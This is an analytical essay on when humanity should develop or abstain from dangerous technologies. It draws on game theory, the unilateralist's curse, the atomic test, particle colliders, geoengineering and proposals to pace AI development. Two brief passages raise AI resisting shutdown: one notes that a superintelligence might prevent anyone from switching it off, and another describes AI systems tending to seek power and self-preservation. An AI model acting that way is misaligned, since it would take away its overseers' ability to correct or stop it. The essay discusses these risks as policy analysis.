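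The table shows what game theorists call an assurance game. A company that cares only about existential risk would abstain if it could be sure that its rival would too, so reliable evidence that the rival has stopped is enough to solve the problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this problem a prisoner's dilemma, but in that game each side does better by building whatever the other does. Real companies also want profits, and real governments want military power, so they may prefer to build whether or not their rivals do. They would then need penalties as well as evidence to abstain.

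A high value of $q$ gives an individual developer a reason to build, but it is not a reason to reject an agreement that everyone abstain. The agreement has to be assessed separately, including the chance that it fails. If a ban holds, the risk is 2%. If it breaks down and someone builds in secret, the risk is perhaps 12%. The ban is then safer than the race in the table if its chance of holding is above 45%, but safer than a single careful developer working alone only if that chance is above 70%. When the real alternative is a race, comparing the ban with a single careful developer therefore sets the required chance of success too high.

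Agreements of this kind are hard to reach. Beckstead and Ord (2014), in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, describe lower existential risk as a global public good that benefits everyone, so even a large country acting in its own citizens' interests may do too little. A single country that refuses to comply can also cause severe problems. The costs of regulation fall on particular industries, while its benefits are spread thinly and mostly invisible.

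### Whether someone will always build it

The chance that a rival will have built the technology grows with time. If the chance is 5% each year, the total reaches 40% after ten years and 92% after fifty. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposes a general version of this idea, the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

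If the conjecture is true, a developer who abstains alone affects only when the technology arrives and who builds it. Even a worldwide ban on one technology would have to last while progress in other fields made the ban easier to break. But the conjecture does not specify when the technology will arrive, and a later arrival may be safer. If research in the meantime cut the rival's risk from 10% to 4%, the careful developer should abstain rather than build now at a 5% risk, even if the rival was certain to build.

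### The unilateralist's curse

Someone might go ahead out of good intentions as well as greed or carelessness. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and proceeds. Even if all twenty wanted what is best for the world, the country with the most optimistic estimate would decide for everyone.

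In their model, each of $N$ agents estimates the value of an initiative, and each estimate is the true value plus an independent random error. If the initiative is harmful and each agent has a probability $p$ of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With normally distributed errors and a true value one standard deviation below zero, $p$ is about 16%, which gives:

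| Agents able to act alone | Chance that someone goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The average of the agents' estimates becomes more accurate as the group grows, but the highest estimate becomes more exaggerated, even though none of the agents is biased.

Whoever builds a dangerous technology first has likely underestimated the danger, so the risk from a rival may be higher than the risk from a typical developer. But the careful developer may also have underestimated it. If others could build the technology and have all declined, a developer who puts the risk at 5% has some reason to think that 5% is too low.

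Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, which says that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the effect. One way is to demand a higher estimate before acting. If the true values of initiatives average zero and vary about as much as the errors do, each of four agents should act only when their own estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. Another is to hold a vote and obey the result, even while disagreeing with it. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss the dangers. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work.

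The obvious objection is that many people who defied their contemporaries turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the people with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it isn't clear whether their principle would have improved history, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* quotes this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be more memorable than failures. Few people remember Thomas Austin, who started a plague of rabbits in Australia by releasing about a dozen in 1859.

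*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse is not a flaw in groups of agents as such, because agents who allow for their own fallibility can avoid it. That is a fair correction to how people often use the idea, but it doesn't help if some agents are overconfident. The historical objection also has less force for existential risk, because humanity has survived every maverick so far and the record cannot include a mistake that nobody survived.

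The curse works in reverse when any one member of a group can block an initiative. If twenty countries must all agree before anyone uses a technology, and its true value is one standard deviation above zero, there is a 97% chance that at least one will wrongly refuse. A rule that protects humanity from reckless optimists can therefore also let a single pessimist block a beneficial technology. If a ban requires ratification by every country, a single optimist can block the ban.

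### What a delay preserves

A society that delays a technology can still develop it later, but deployment may be irreversible. Nobody can take back a weapon design once it is published, and a superintelligence might prevent anyone from switching it off. This is a reason to delay even when present evidence favors deployment. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a similar argument about building on wilderness in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974).

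For example, a technology might be equally likely to have a 1% or a 39% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, while abstaining forever might carry a total risk of 10%. Deploying now has an average risk of 20%, so a permanent ban is safer. But if ten years of research would reveal which figure was right, humanity could wait, then deploy the technology if it was safe and abandon it if it wasn't. If the background risk over those ten years was 1%, the overall risk would be 6%. The value of keeping the option open is the four-percentage-point reduction in risk compared with a permanent ban.

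The option value of waiting depends on learning something and being able to act on it. If rivals will deploy the technology whatever the research shows, waiting has no option value. Option value is also a weaker reason to wait when a deployment is easy to undo, since a limited trial may teach people more than a delay. In a case study published with Beckstead and Ord's chapter, Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warn that geoengineering may be difficult or impossible to retreat from once it has begun.

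A pause also has to end at the right time to preserve the option of developing the technology. Suppose a ten-year pause would allow researchers to cut a technology's transition risk from 20% to 5%. With 1% of background risk, the total would be about 6%. But if the technology is essential to a good future, a pause that never ends leads to permanent stagnation. The pause is then safer than deploying now only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 15%. That chance isn't negligible for a long pause, because the people who run a ban may grow attached to it and the skills needed to develop the technology may disappear.

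Pauses can also collapse. Developers may stockpile equipment during a pause and rush to use it when the pause collapses, leaving less time for safety work than if there had been no pause. If a collapse raised the transition risk to 30%, the pause in the example would still be better than deploying now as long as its chance of collapsing was below about 58%.

Enforcing a ban may be dangerous too. Inspectors have to find hidden work, and as a technology becomes cheaper they have to watch more people. A government with that much surveillance could make itself impossible to remove. Countries that threatened to attack secret facilities might start the kind of war they were trying to prevent. An added risk of 0.1% a year would add up to about 1% over a ten-year pause, but about 18% over a 200-year ban. The danger of enforcement is therefore a much stronger objection to long bans than to short ones.

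### Giving up AI for ever or for now

Some people who give great weight to the distant future argue that abstaining from advanced AI forever could be nearly as bad as extinction. Humanity might live on Earth for another 100,000 years, much as it does now, until an asteroid or a supervolcano destroyed it. If settling other star systems required AI, humanity would have achieved perhaps a billionth of what it could have. Even if there were only a 50% chance that AI was essential, giving up AI forever would lose about half the expected value of the future.

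It is hard to know whether AI is essential in this sense. Advocates say that some scientific projects might take millennia without it, but that would delay the projects rather than prevent them. The main danger of such a long delay is that humanity might not survive it, so the argument depends partly on the background risk. The argument also counts only against abstaining for ever, not against a 50-year pause.

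Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI now, but in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities* they write that humanity should first massively improve its understanding and then build superintelligence "someday". They want the ban because they think superintelligence would very probably kill everyone if developers continued as they are, and that there would be no second chance. They don't base it on the precautionary principle. They also reject a future under tight control, and say that a civilisation locked for ever into today's values would be dystopian.

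Their position avoids the charge of choosing stagnation, but a treaty with no end date still needs some way to end. They don't give a test for when humanity would understand enough, and governments might never agree on one. By contrast, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 50,000 people have signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The letter's conditions make the ban temporary in principle, but a determined minority of scientists could keep it in force indefinitely by withholding consensus.

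### The reversal test

Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh point out that once a technology is available, "even a decision to do nothing is still a decision". People often treat abstention as a neutral choice that needs no defence. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Ord propose a way to detect a bias towards leaving things as they are. If someone thinks increasing some quantity would be bad, we should ask whether decreasing it would be good. If they think both changes would be bad, they should explain why the present level is the best one. If they can't, they may be favouring it only because it is the present level.

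Bostrom and Ord wrote about enhancing human intelligence, but their reversal test also applies to dangerous technologies. Someone who opposes further research on engineered microbes can be asked whether the world would be safer if biologists forgot the last twenty years of that research. If the answer is yes, the position is consistent. If it is no, perhaps because the research produced vaccines, the person needs a reason to think the next twenty years will be different.

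This challenge has good answers, and Bostrom and Ord allow for them. The change itself may be costly or risky. Developing a technology can be dangerous when the transition risk is high, while giving up what we already have would leave us less protected. Someone could then prefer the present position to either change without being biased. So the test shows that abstaining needs the same kind of defence as developing, not that abstaining is wrong.

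A variation on the test is to ask whether someone who objects to building an asteroid-deflection system would keep one that already existed and worked. The answer helps identify which risk worries them. If they would keep it, they accept living with such a system, so their objection must be to the process of building one. Wanting to dismantle it would instead show that they are worried about the lasting danger of misuse, which careful construction would do little to reduce.

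The test also applies to the speed of progress. Anyone who thinks AI should advance at exactly its current pace needs to explain why competition between a few companies has produced the right one.

### Choosing which technologies come first

Abstaining from one technology doesn't require slowing the others, which is the idea behind differential technological development. If a new kind of weapon will exist in 15 years and a defence against it in 20, humanity will be exposed for five years. At a risk of 0.5% a year, that adds up to about 2.5%. Bringing the defence forward by four years would cut the total to 0.5%, and so would delaying the weapon by four years.

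Hastening the defence has a practical advantage because one laboratory or country can do it without anyone else's agreement. Delaying the weapon requires everyone who could build it to wait, which again raises the problems of rivals and enforcement.

The main difficulty is that many technologies are both dangerous and protective. In 2001 Australian researchers who were modifying mousepox, a virus that usually doesn't kill mice, accidentally produced a version that killed 60% of them, including mice that were immune to the original. By 2003 another team had raised the figure to 100%, but had also found treatments that could protect the mice. Beckstead and Ord describe a similar dispute over experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said the work helped with vaccines and monitoring natural outbreaks. Critics replied that it did little for vaccines,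 and that laboratories sequence natural samples too slowly for it to be much use in monitoring.

In cases like these, research shortens the period of exposure only if it brings defence forward by more than attack. In the example of the weapon, a project that brought both the weapon and the defence forward by three years would leave the five years of exposure unchanged. A project that brought the defence forward by one year and the weapon by three would lengthen the exposure to seven years, even if everyone working on it wanted only to protect people. Researchers rarely know these numbers in advance, and those who hope to publish their work have an incentive to be optimistic about them.

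The same problem arises with AI. Amodei writes that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious ones. That may be true, but it is a reason to develop a stronger system only if the system's contribution to defence outweighs the new dangers it creates, including the help it gives to whoever builds the next one.

### The proposals to pace AI

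In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They warn that AI may soon automate AI research, and that its capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control them. They also say that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, makes the stronger claim in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

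However, the statement asks the United States government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make a collective delay possible. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Someone could support it without knowing whether a delay will ever be necessary, because the tools would be valuable if there were even a moderate chance of needing them.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers may build AI systems above a specified level of capability, either within one country or internationally. The group's earlier plan put international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but the group now thinks it may be good to start at home. Starting at home is easier, but until other countries join, it is a form of unilateral abstention. The country then faces the same problem as a company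 that abstains alone, because its rivals may continue development.

Amodei goes further than the July statement. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) calls for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, though not to halt training or technical progress. He argues that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. His plan has three steps:

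1. Companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic has committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that they keep it.

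The step that Anthropic is taking alone, admitting evaluators, provides the evidence that an assurance game requires. It is not abstention, since a company can admit evaluators and continue at full speed. The slowing itself is to be done collectively. In November Amodei added an outline for legislation, which includes speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement.

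A company could also set a speed limit for itself. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that a developer work out how fast it can safely advance and promise to go no faster, unless it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. This exception turns the careful developer's argument into a rule. If every company had the same exception and considered its rivals less cautious, the limits would restrain nobody, so their effect depends greatly on who decides whether a competitor is demonstrably less cautious.

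| Proposal | Who would hold back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | nobody yet, but possibly all leading developers later | not specified |
| Amodei | companies in democratic countries, then others if possible | long enough for safety work to keep up |
| Forethought | one company | until a less cautious rival would overtake it |
| Future of Life Institute | everyone | until there is scientific consensus and public support |
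| Yudkowsky and Soares | everyone | no end date, but not for ever |

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. Such a pause would largely remove the danger from authoritarian states if it could be enforced. A few decades without the benefits would also matter little to someone who counts future generations. The disagreement would then be mostly about how much safer AI would be after a pause, and whether the pause would ever end.

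## How good the estimates are in actual cases

To compare developing a technology with abstaining, people need to estimate the risk of each, but in most real decisions they have estimated only the risk of developing it. Baum examines this choice for four technologies: the first atomic bomb, radio messages to extraterrestrials, stratospheric geoengineering and artificial general intelligence. Particle colliders are also worth examining because physicists published explicit bounds on their risk.

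### The first atomic test

In 1942, at a meeting of about eight physicists at Berkeley, Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If the explosion heated the air enough to start this reaction, the energy released might heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere.

Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview in which the physicist Hans Bethe recalls what happened next. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, told his superior, Arthur Compton, about the worry. Bethe calculated that the reaction was extremely unlikely and soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer.

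Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later wrote out the argument in full. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces energy faster than it loses it, and hot air loses energy quickly because its electrons radiate it away. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react at such temperatures, so the three scientists assumed that the nuclei react about as often as they collide. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, though by a factor of only about 1.6 where the margin was smallest. For the reaction to have any chance of spreading, a bomb would also have had to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius. That would have taken a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far larger than any then planned. The three still acknowledged a remote possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and called for further work.

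The paper containing these closing doubts is dated August 1946, over a year after the July 1945 test, but Baum presents them as what the physicists thought when they took the risk. Their wartime reasoning was probably similar, though we can't confirm that from the later paper. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood settled the question by calculating what a runaway reaction would require. For example, the oceans would have to contain twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they do, and the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons.

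The only reported probability comes from Compton, and sources give three versions of it. The writer Pearl Buck interviewed him for a magazine in 1959. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, by the physicist Adrian Kent, she reported that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*, the historian James Hershberg gives it as three in ten million.

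Bethe wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had been no chance of ignition. Kent is less sure that Buck misunderstood him, because Compton apparently never corrected a report that made him look willing to risk humanity's survival. Kent wrote to Bethe in 2000 about the figure of three in a million, and Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up and that it was far too large. Kent also found nothing in the physicists' paper from which anyone could derive a probability. The figure is therefore best read as the risk Compton may have thought acceptable. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million means about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting later generations.

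Buck quotes Compton as saying that abstaining, even if it meant slavery under the Nazis, would be better than a chance of ending mankind. By the time of the test, however, Germany had surrendered. The alternative to the bomb was an invasion of Japan, which would have killed a great many people but did not threaten human survival. There is no sign that anyone estimated the existential risk of going without the bomb. The physicists also considered only the danger of the explosion itself, although the lasting danger came from the arsenals that followed.

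Scientists and soldiers made the decision. Daniel Ellsberg later wrote that he had found no evidence that the physicists raised the matter with civilian leaders. In 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman worried that an underwater test might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought the case for running even a slight risk of such a disaster looked very weak to an outsider. He mainly feared that the public would turn against science if it learned how weak the argument was.

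### Particle colliders

In 1999 newspapers reported fears that the new Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States might destroy the Earth. The scenario that physicists took most seriously involved strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might be more stable than ordinary matter. If the collider made a small, negatively charged lump of it, called a strangelet, the lump might absorb atomic nuclei until it had converted the whole planet into strange matter.

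This comparison is unusually simple, because a world without the collider is almost exactly as safe as a world with a harmless one. Kent allows that basic physics has a small chance of leading to a discovery that saves many lives, but it also has a small chance of leading to a harmful one. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on the risk of running the collider.

Two groups of physicists argued that nature had already done the experiment. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon with great energy for 4.5 billion years, and the Moon is still there. Strangelets made in space would also have fallen into stars and destroyed them, and astronomers see too few exploding stars for that to be common. Kent turns the groups' limits on the risk into expected deaths, using a world population of six billion:

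| Evidence | Highest risk over ten years of running | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, favourable assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon, less favourable | 2 in 1 million | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Exploding stars, main result | 2 in 100 million | 120 |

These figures are upper limits, and the true risk may well be zero. Both groups also had theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets could not exist. Kent sets those reasons aside and asks whether the limits alone would be reassuring. His test is whether we would go ahead if the risk were exactly as high as the limit. Nobody would have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, so a limit of 120 expected deaths is not reassuring.

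The physicists who used exploding stars wrote that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. But if the risk were as high as their limit allowed, running it for that long would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The group that used the Moon at first described a limit of 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". It withdrew such remarks after Kent objected, and said that its case rested on the theoretical arguments. As Kent understands it, the American government had approved the experiment based partly on the first version, and he knows of no attempt to seek approval again. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to that version.

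Kent derives a stricter standard from British rules on nuclear waste, which cap the yearly risk of an accident that might kill around five people at about one in a million. Killing six billion people is more than a billion times as bad, so a consistent limit for global catastrophe would be about $10^{-15}$ a year. If the disaster would also prevent $10^{17}$ future lives, the limit falls to about $10^{-22}$. Kent answers the complaint that such limits would stop all progress by arguing that more theoretical work and a gradual series of trial experiments could almost certainly have greatly lowered the upper bound on RHIC's risk.

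Some people involved in the decision preferred an "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk of extinction if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion a year. Kent objects that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by saying that far more die of natural causes. Comparing the total risk with and without the collider supports his objection, because the asteroid risk is the same in both cases and so cannot be a reason to run the collider.

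### When the argument itself may be wrong

The fears returned with the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), this time about microscopic black holes. Physicists published no probability for that disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main safety study, gave odds below $10^{-40}$ at a conference. Any argument, including Mangano's, is far more likely than that to contain a mistake, so we can learn little about the actual risk from his figure.

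In *Probing the Improbable*, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg make this point precisely. A safety report gives only the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is right. Call that chance $a$, let $w$ be the chance that the argument is wrong, and let $b$ be the chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is

$$(1-w)\,a+w\,b.$$

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, the risk is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a mistake then adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times the reported figure.

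A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake is not pessimistic. One analysis of biomedical journals estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospitals get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on them. The strangelet argument based on exploding stars has around 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give about a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

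Mistakes can enter at three levels, which Ord and his co-authors illustrate from history:

- **Theory.** In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which also heats it.
- **Model.** In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
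- **Calculation.** A Mars probe was lost in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The collider reports also had a flaw. If the laws of physics did allow planets to be destroyed in this way, the only surviving observers would be on planets that happened to escape, and they too would see an intact Moon. Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after RHIC started running. Their corrected argument put the risk below one in a trillion a year, which still supported the reports' conclusion, but the experts who approved the machine had not noticed the flaw.

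The correction has a weakness, because it depends on a number that is even harder to estimate than the original risk. For the same report of one in a billion, these are all defensible:

| Chance that the argument is wrong | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 2 in 1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

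The paper acknowledges that nobody knows what to put in the middle column for the LHC. A flaw in a proof of safety does not make disaster likely. Even if Konopinski had misplaced a decimal point, the atmosphere would very probably not have burned. The paper's method therefore shows that a tiny estimate deserves little trust, but cannot produce a better estimate.

A second, independent argument helps more. The LHC study argued that black holes would evaporate at once, that any which did not would keep their electric charge unless our physics were wrong in another way as well, and that dense stars would already have been destroyed if stable black holes were dangerous. If each of these three arguments had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the mistakes were unrelated, the chance that all three were wrong would be 1 in a billion. But Kent warns that arguments about colliders often share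 assumptions. If all three relied on one assumption with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, the chance that all of them failed would be at least 1 in 10,000. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he recommends that one group make the case for safety while another looks for flaws in it.

This kind of error matters most when the reported risk is tiny. A small chance that the argument is wrong might raise a risk of 10% to 10.001%, which wouldn't change any decision. The difficulty with large risks is that nobody has a good argument for a particular number.

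### Cooling the planet

Stratospheric geoengineering differs from the collider because abstaining is dangerous too. Baum points out that people cannot cool themselves by sweating once the wet bulb temperature, a combined measure of heat and humidity, passes 35°C. No place passed that limit when he wrote, but in some warming scenarios much of the world's land sometimes would, and anyone there without air conditioning would die. Going ahead is dangerous because, as the first section explained, a war or pandemic might interrupt the work and bring the warming back within years.

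Baum offers no total for either side, but he cites an estimate that the chance of nuclear war is between 0.1% and 1% a year. Over a century, that comes to between 9.5% and 63%. The war could happen without geoengineering, so the programme adds only the chance that sudden warming would make an otherwise survivable war fatal to humanity.

Ord puts the existential risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000 over the next century. Suppose geoengineering would remove all of that risk, but every nuclear war would stop the injections and cause sudden warming. If the yearly chance of nuclear war is 0.1%, geoengineering lowers total risk only if the sudden warming raises the chance that such a war ends in existential catastrophe by less than about 1 percentage point. If the yearly chance is 1%, the limit is 0.16 percentage points. Nobody can say whether the real increase is above or below these limits.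 The calculation also leaves out wars that warming itself might cause and wars over who controls the world's temperature.

Baum concluded there was no good answer yet. He thought it quite plausible that civilisation could endure the worst of ordinary warming but not its sudden return. In that case humanity should abstain, however painful the warming became. This is too strong if it means that the probabilities don't matter, because a small chance of collapse from ordinary warming could outweigh a much smaller chance of an interrupted programme. His advice to cut emissions is easier to accept, since this makes ordinary warming milder and leaves less warming to return if the programme is interrupted.

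No one has yet had to decide whether to start the programme. But a single country could start it, and that country's estimate of the danger might be the most optimistic in the world.

### How much risk comes from everything else

The comparison requires an estimate of background risk, and natural risks are the best understood part of it. Astronomers think an asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Kent puts the annual risk of extinction from asteroids at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion, allowing for the chance that some people would survive.

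For all natural dangers together, including unknown ones, the best evidence is that our species has lasted about 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of natural extinction were $\mu$, the chance of surviving that long would be

$$e^{-200{,}000\,\mu}.$$

If the yearly risk of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance that humanity would have survived this long would be less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. The chance would be 10% at a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, so the true risk is probably below that too. The argument assumes that people today are no easier to wipe out than people in the Stone Age. It may also suffer from the problem that Tegmark and Bostrom noticed, since only a species that has survived can look back on its record.

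Writers can easily leave out an estimate's unit of time. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) gives the bound of 1 in 14,000 without one, next to other figures that cover a whole century. As a yearly limit, the bound allows a risk of up to 0.7% per century, 70 times Ord's estimate for natural risk. If it were read as a limit per century, it would allow slightly less than his estimate.

No such record exists for dangers that people have created. With a yearly risk of 0.5%, humanity would still have had a 67% chance of surviving the 80 years since the first nuclear weapons. Estimates of the total risk this century therefore rest on judgement, and they differ in what they count. Cremer and Kemp list Ord's 1 in 6, another scholar's figure of more than 1 in 4, and the astronomer Martin Rees's 1 in 2. Rees's figure includes a collapse of civilisation, from which humanity might recover,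 so it cannot be compared directly with the others.

### Surveys and forecasts about AI

Baum supposes that an AI system has a 50% chance of killing everyone and that humanity has a 60% chance of dying out without it. He made up both numbers to show what the decision would require. Many people have since estimated the chance that AI kills everyone, but almost nobody has estimated the chance that humanity dies out without it.

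In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. It asked some of them how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%. Others were asked how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%. The second question covers only some of the disasters in the first, so its answer should have been lower. The change in wording instead doubled the median, which suggests that many of the researchers had no settled estimate.

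Experts also differ in how well they know the arguments. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power and self-preservation. This idea is central to many of the arguments. So someone who has built AI systems for twenty years may have thought very little about whether one could kill everyone.

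The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more careful method in 2022. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, who spent months making estimates and trying to persuade one another. Their median probabilities of human extinction by 2100 included these:

| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered germs | 0.01% | 1% |
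| Any cause | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters' and experts' estimates barely converged, even after each group saw the other's reasons. Superforecasters have good records on questions that are settled within a year or two, but this is weak evidence that they can judge the risk of a disaster that has never happened. Experts know more about the subject, but people who already fear a danger are more likely to study it. Both this tournament and the AI Impacts survey predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, so their participants may have changed their minds.

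Neither exercise included a question about how likely a catastrophe would be if nobody developed advanced AI. Subtracting the risk from AI from the total risk gives a rough estimate of about 0.6% for the superforecasters and 3% for the experts. If AI removed all of this other risk as soon as it arrived, then by the superforecasters' figures developing it would be slightly safer than abstaining, and by the experts' figures the two would be equally safe. If AI removed only half of it, abstaining would be safer by both sets of figures.

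Subtraction is unreliable here, however, partly because medians do not have to add up. The participants were also imagining a world with AI, which might make engineered germs easier to produce or easier to stop, so their 1% for germs is not an estimate for a world without AI. Forecasts of extinction by 2100 also leave out permanent stagnation and whatever a long abstention would risk after that date. A useful survey would ask the same people to estimate the risk if AI arrives on schedule, if it arrives twenty years later, and if it never arrives.

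Estimates like these are still better than nothing. *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares them with the warnings of engineers before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. The engineers had no large set of trials, but their judgement was still the best available guide to whether to launch. For AI, however, a range from 0.4% to 10% is far too wide to settle a comparison with an equally uncertain background risk.

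### Criticism of how the field makes its estimates

Cremer and Kemp think there is a more basic problem than a shortage of data. They argue that the best-known work on existential risk depends on what they call a techno-utopian approach, which combines the total view of population, an overriding concern for the distant future and the hope that technology will transform human beings. Few people hold all three beliefs, yet the beliefs affect the probability estimates, because under them a society that lived well for a billion years without much new technology would count as an existential catastrophe.

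They recommend studying the chance of extinction separately from the question of which futures would be good. People who disagree about stagnation could then use the same estimate, because they would know whether a 10% existential risk from abstaining meant a 10% chance of extinction, or a 1% chance of extinction and a 9% chance of stagnation. Anyone choosing between developing a technology and abstaining would still have to decide how bad stagnation would be.

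Another complaint is that researchers examine dangers one at a time and ask whether each could kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp prefer the approach of climate scientists, who also consider how exposed and vulnerable people are and what dangers the response might create. One of their examples is a solar flare that interrupts geoengineering. The particles used in geoengineering seem fairly harmless by themselves, and a solar flare need not threaten human survival, but together they might be disastrous. Adding up separate dangers leaves out such combinations.

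Cremer and Kemp also suggest that estimates of abstention are missing because most of the field treats stopping a technology as infeasible, and so has little reason to work out how safe stopping would be. They reply that governments have given up technologies before. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt its enemy's supplies, and a 1976 convention against such weapons seems to have ended most research on them. This is a real precedent, but weather control was easier to give up than AI would be, since nobody expected it to bring the wealth or power that AI developers hope for.

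Their doubts about numbers also apply to their own proposals. They object that nobody can tell years in advance which future technologies will be dangerous, or therefore which to speed up and which to slow down. But a government that prefers bans and moratoriums, as they do, must also know which technologies to ban. If it refused to state a probability, it would still be making that judgement, and the judgement would be harder to criticise.

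A more serious problem is that the people who make the estimates may share the same errors. The field is small, a few very rich donors fund much of it, and most of its researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. Averaging many estimates removes errors only when the errors are independent. If a hundred researchers have read the same books and learned the same arguments, their average may be little better than one careful estimate.

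### When even the direction is unknown

Sometimes nobody knows even whether an action raises or lowers existential risk, let alone by how much. In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a message to a star cluster 25,000 light years away. Baum explains that beings who received such a message might share knowledge that solved many of humanity's problems, or might enslave or kill us, and he knows of no good reason to be confident of either outcome. The astronomers sent the message without any general agreement that it was safe, and no reply can arrive for about 50,000 years.

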